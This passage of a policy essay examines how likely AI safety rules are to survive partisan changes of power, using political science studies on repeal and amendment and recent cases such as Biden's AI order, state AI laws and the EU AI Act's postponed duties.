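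Here U is the majority party's unity and M is the number of chambers in which it was in the minority over the previous ten years. If a party had controlled both chambers throughout, M would be 0 and its unity would make no difference to the probability of repeal. The model implies that when Republicans took over Congress in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity raised that probability by 208%, roughly tripling it.

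Neither party has recently been out of power for that long. If M counts each chamber in each two-year Congress, the Republicans of 1995 had an M of 9 out of 10. If Democrats pass an AI law in 2027 and Republicans win back both chambers in 2029, Republicans will have an M of 6. If the effect of unity grows steadily with M, the same increase in unity would then roughly double the risk instead of tripling it. This is a rough extrapolation from data that end in 2012, but it suggests that frequent changes of power endanger a law less than a party's return after a long absence.

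Republicans also had a score of 6 in 2017, when they controlled Congress and the White House. They had promised for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* recounts that Republicans had held more than fifty symbolic votes against the law but failed to repeal most of it.

Some of Ragusa and Birkhead's examples fit poorly with their description of repeals as contests between two "teams" over national policy. For example, a Republican Congress repealed much of the Glass-Steagall Act, a 1930s banking law, with many Democratic votes, and President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed the repeal.

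### Whether support from both parties protects a law

Patashnik also cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that a bill supported only by the majority party is more likely to be repealed than one that passes with the same number of votes but is supported by half of each party. He explains that a party that was united against a bill may still be angry when it returns to power, and that parties are good at mobilizing opposition.

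In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied when Congress amends significant laws. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and Senate when a law passed both affected how likely Congress was to amend it later. They argue that a unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from future changes.

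The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A compromise can be safe from repeal but still likely to change, because it may contain provisions that each side accepted reluctantly and hopes to revise. Amendments can also strengthen a law, and Maltzman and Shipan count laws that Congress strengthened as well as those it weakened. A party that controls Congress and the presidency can still pass a law with help from its opponents, so a law passed under unified government didn't necessarily pass on a party-line vote.

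Any federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would come from a Democratic Congress, and would need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. The studies suggest that a later Congress would be fairly unlikely to repeal such a law outright but might soon amend it, so its supporters would need to keep watching it after it passed.

The way Congress considers a bill also seems to affect how long the law lasts. *The roots of legislative durability*, a University of Texas dissertation, examined 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable provisions had usually gone through long deliberation and several committees in both chambers. Congress had usually passed them before the last moments of a session and after gaining experience in the subject. Bills with unrelated provisions attached tended to produce less durable law.

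On these measures, an AI law would start at a disadvantage, because Congress has little experience of regulating AI. The ban on state AI laws that House Republicans tried to enact through a budget bill in 2025 would also have had a poor chance of lasting. But careful deliberation may not itself make laws last, since legislators may have more time to deliberate on uncontroversial subjects, where laws would survive anyway.

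### Beneficiaries, investment and backlash

A law's survival may depend less on who voted for it than on who would lose if it were repealed. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik compares reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading, and finds that lasting reforms replace the existing arrangement of interests around a policy with a new one. They do this by giving some groups benefits worth defending, weakening or dividing opponents, and leading companies and consumers to make investments that would lose value if the policy ended.

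Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, shows how quickly this can happen. Soon after it became law, President Lyndon Johnson invited leaders of the American Medical Association to the White House and got one of them to promise, in front of reporters, that doctors would obey it. Patashnik and Zelizer say Johnson was confident because he expected older people to defend their new benefits and the public to turn against doctors who refused to treat them.

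The Affordable Care Act had a harder start. Some of its costs were visible immediately, while several of its main benefits began three or four years later. Opponents fought it in Congress, state legislatures and the courts. They eventually got rid of the requirement to buy insurance, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control Medicare's costs. The ban on charging people more because of existing illnesses survived. So did the expansion of Medicaid, because millions of people depended on it and governors, hospitals and insurers had a stake in it.

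Patashnik notes that the public had favored the ban and disliked the insurance requirement from the beginning, so early polls predicted which would last. He thinks polls are less useful on most other laws, because the issues are complicated and people don't yet know how a law will affect them. Organized groups notice costs and benefits that ordinary voters miss, and he considers the groups' support more important in the long run. Polls showing large majorities in favor of AI safeguards are therefore weak evidence that particular safeguards would last.

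AI safety rules resemble the policies Patashnik considers most at risk, which impose large, immediate losses on particular groups while spreading their benefits thinly across everyone else. A few developers would pay for testing and incident reports. Everyone else would benefit if the rules prevented accidents, but nobody would see the accidents that were avoided. He similarly argues that public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease may do a great deal of good without building a broad group of supporters.

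A testing rule could gain defenders in industry. Auditing firms would lose business if it ended, and developers that had already paid for testing might not want new competitors to avoid the expense. Those developers would probably defend the version they found easiest to meet, so the rule might survive in a form that did little for safety.

Legal design can help a policy survive, but only to a point. Some scholars argue that the politicians who write a law can include procedures that keep favoring their side after they leave office, a strategy called deck stacking. Patashnik and Zelizer reply that the losing side usually gets some of its own preferences into the law, and that later politicians can undo the original choices. Stuart Kasdin, a researcher interviewed in the same Niskanen Center program, finds that funding a program through the tax code or entitlements, which don't need a new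 vote each year, can help it survive.

### AI safety rules by legal form

The main AI safety rules have very different legal foundations:

| Form | Example | Who can end or weaken it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Biden's 2023 order on AI | Any later president | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Office created without a statute | AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department, or Congress through its budget | Renamed in June 2025, with much of its testing role intact |
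| State statute | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | The state legislature, Congress or the courts | California's is in force, and New York's begins on January 1, 2027 |
| Voluntary accord | White House accord of September 2026 | Any company that stops complying | Signed, but not legally enforceable |
| European Union regulation | AI Act | The European Parliament and member governments, on a proposal from the European Commission | Partly in force, with some duties postponed |

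Biden's executive order on AI is the clearest case of a rule that ended when the other party took power. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it, so the new administration had no separate regulation to repeal.

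Even so, some of the order's policies lasted. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced Biden's instructions on how federal agencies should use AI, but still required agencies to test high-impact systems before using them. This requirement applied to the government's own purchases and operations. It did not require AI developers to disclose anything, and the order's more contentious demand on private companies did not return.

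The AI Safety Institute also had no statute to protect it. The Commerce Department had set it up under Biden to test advanced models and develop standards. In June 2025, under Trump, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But the department also told it to keep making voluntary testing agreements with developers and to examine risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

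The institute was more useful to AI companies than the reporting duty, because it gave them a single place in the government to discuss testing. In 2024, large AI companies had joined an appeal asking Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. That fits Patashnik's account, although the administration's interest in national security may explain the outcome equally well. The institute still depends on annual funding, so Congress could weaken it without abolishing it.

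State statutes are harder for a president to remove. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, almost two years after Trump returned to office, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Democrats control the governments of New York and California, so the main threat to their AI laws comes from Washington. Trump's 2025 order puts pressure on state AI laws but does not by itself cancel them.

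Congress could preempt these state laws, and agreement between the parties may threaten them more than deadlock, which leaves them in place. A compromise like the FRONTIER Act would replace some state duties with federal ones. The overall effect on safety would depend on how strong the federal duties were and whether later Congresses kept them.

The White House accord has the weakest legal foundation of the five. It has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing, though Trump called it "morally binding". Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

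Any company can stop complying with the accord, so a future president would not need to repeal it. But Republicans may find similar requirements easier to accept in a later law because a Republican president sponsored the accord. If the companies hire permanent auditors, those auditors may also have a reason to defend such a law. Johnson could rely on millions of Medicare beneficiaries when he got the doctors' promise in public, but nobody has a comparable personal stake in whether an AI company keeps its board committee.

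The EU AI Act is the best protected against a change of power. It applies directly in all 27 member countries, so a new government in one of them can't repeal it. Changing it requires a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and agreement between the European Parliament and the member governments. Those institutions still postponed some of its main requirements before they took effect.

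### Rules their own supporters weakened

The postponed duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling medical devices. The first were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on July 27, six days earlier. It moved the start dates for two groups of high-risk systems:

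| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

When the European Commission proposed a delay to the AI Act in November 2025, the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause. European leaders had also become more worried about falling behind the United States and China. Party hostility is a poor explanation for the delay, since Ursula von der Leyen headed the Commission both then and when it proposed the Act in 2021. The 2024 elections moved the Parliament to the right, which may have made agreement easier, but no new governing majority had come in promising to undo the Act.

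The postponement did not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates and had begun in August 2025. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. A study of amendments would therefore have to count both the delay and the new bans.

In Colorado, the party that passed the state's 2024 AI law also replaced it. The law required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis signed the replacement in May 2026, so companies never had to comply with the original duties.

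Democrats controlled Colorado's governorship and both chambers of its legislature throughout. Technology companies and other businesses lobbied against the law, and Governor Polis shared many of their objections. Trump's executive order on state AI laws criticized Colorado's by name, but it came in December 2025, four months after the legislature voted for the first delay. The order could therefore have influenced the law's replacement, but not that delay.

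New York Democrats also weakened the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Most Republican state senators had voted for the stricter version.

Patashnik and Zelizer give an older example of the same process. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks with support from both parties. After Vice President George H. W. Bush won the presidency two years later, he pushed for new corporate tax breaks that undermined the reform, even though his party had kept the White House. Some COVID-19 vaccine requirements likewise ended while the party that had introduced them was still in power.

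These cases show that a rule can fail without partisan hostility. They were not chosen at random, though, and both the Colorado law and the delayed European duties mainly concerned discrimination and ordinary product safety, not catastrophic risks. A hostile successor may also remove a rule faster and more fully than the people who wrote it would. The federal reporting duty in Biden's order disappeared completely, while the EU's duties still have a start date and Colorado still has an AI law.

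Delay also matters more for AI rules than for most others. A 16-month wait makes little difference to a building standard that will apply for fifty years, but several generations of AI models can appear in 16 months, and companies may build them into products before the rules take effect.

### Whether AI safety advocates should choose a side

Some AI safety advocates want to keep allies in both parties, while others want to join the left openly. The first group argues that a partisan cause stalls because advocates with only one party's support must start again each time that party loses power. Heninger draws this lesson from American environmentalism in an essay for AI Impacts. He says the movement gained no popularity by becoming partisan, while legislation became harder to pass and executive policy fluctuated.

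Besides advising activists to find a few sympathetic Republicans, he warns against "mission creep," in which a movement gradually adopts its allies' positions on unrelated issues. Fewer people will agree with a movement on the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than on the environment alone. He also recommends local campaigns, because local politics is less partisan and produces unusual partnerships. Even after a partisan divide appears, he says, activists should not abandon one party, because the divide can always get worse.

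Others in this group argue that AI safety advocates can lose credibility by campaigning on unrelated issues. If an astronomer warned that an asteroid might hit the Earth but spent the rest of her time campaigning about zoning, people would wonder how serious the asteroid was. They accept that AI safety involves politics, since it requires laws and treaties, but they want advocates to take positions only on questions that bear directly on preventing disaster.

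The best argument for keeping AI safety bipartisan and separate from other causes is that laws passed by one party face a higher risk of repeal, according to the survival studies. The weakest premise is that support in both parties is enough to make a law last. The 1986 tax reform had such support and still unraveled, and Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that mixed coalitions often produce laws that Congress soon revises. Avoiding other causes may also leave advocates without the organized groups that Patashnik thinks a reform needs. A labor union, for example, has members, money and a reason to stay involved after a law passes, but it is unlikely to support a movement that refuses to discuss jobs.

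The other group says the industry has already allied itself with the right, so opposition to it will naturally form on the left, among people who favor regulation and distrust big business. They argue that if safety advocates stay neutral, another movement will lead that opposition. Some in this group think organized labor is the best ally, because job losses could bring in far more people than fear of extinction has. Others say political neutrality led safety-minded researchers to work for AI companies, where they helped build the technology they feared.

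This argument is strongest on what happens after a law passes. Workers who could lose their own protections would be a more dependable constituency than a general public that expresses support in polls. Maltzman and Shipan's findings also suggest that a united party can write a clearer law and protect it better than a loose alliance can. The Affordable Care Act passed without Republican votes and mostly survived a Republican government.

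The weakest premise is that only one coalition is available. Republicans in New York, Utah and Florida have supported state AI rules, and the industry's own super PACs have backed candidates in both parties. Some advocates conclude instead that if the left will oppose the industry anyway, the movement's effort is better spent on Republicans. The proposed allies may also want different rules. Many people on the left regard AI as overhyped and care more about its present harms, and a union could win job protections without seeking tests of advanced models. The Affordable Care Act is an encouraging example only for a law that gives millions of people something they would miss.

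The two groups also disagree about how much the climate comparison proves. Some advocates argue that most countries have pursued climate policy without such a deep partisan divide, and that practical difficulties have slowed progress more than polarization has. Others respond that cheaper clean energy allowed some progress without strong government action, and that AI safety may not advance this way if it remains expensive and companies gain by skipping it.

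The choice also depends on how long a rule must last. Advocates who expect the most dangerous systems within a few years have reason to accept a one-party law that might be repealed in a decade, provided its duties begin soon. Those who expect slower progress need rules that can survive several changes of government. The level of government matters just as much. Democrats in Sacramento or Albany can pass a safety law on their own, but those in Washington need Republican votes in the Senate to pass one before 2029.
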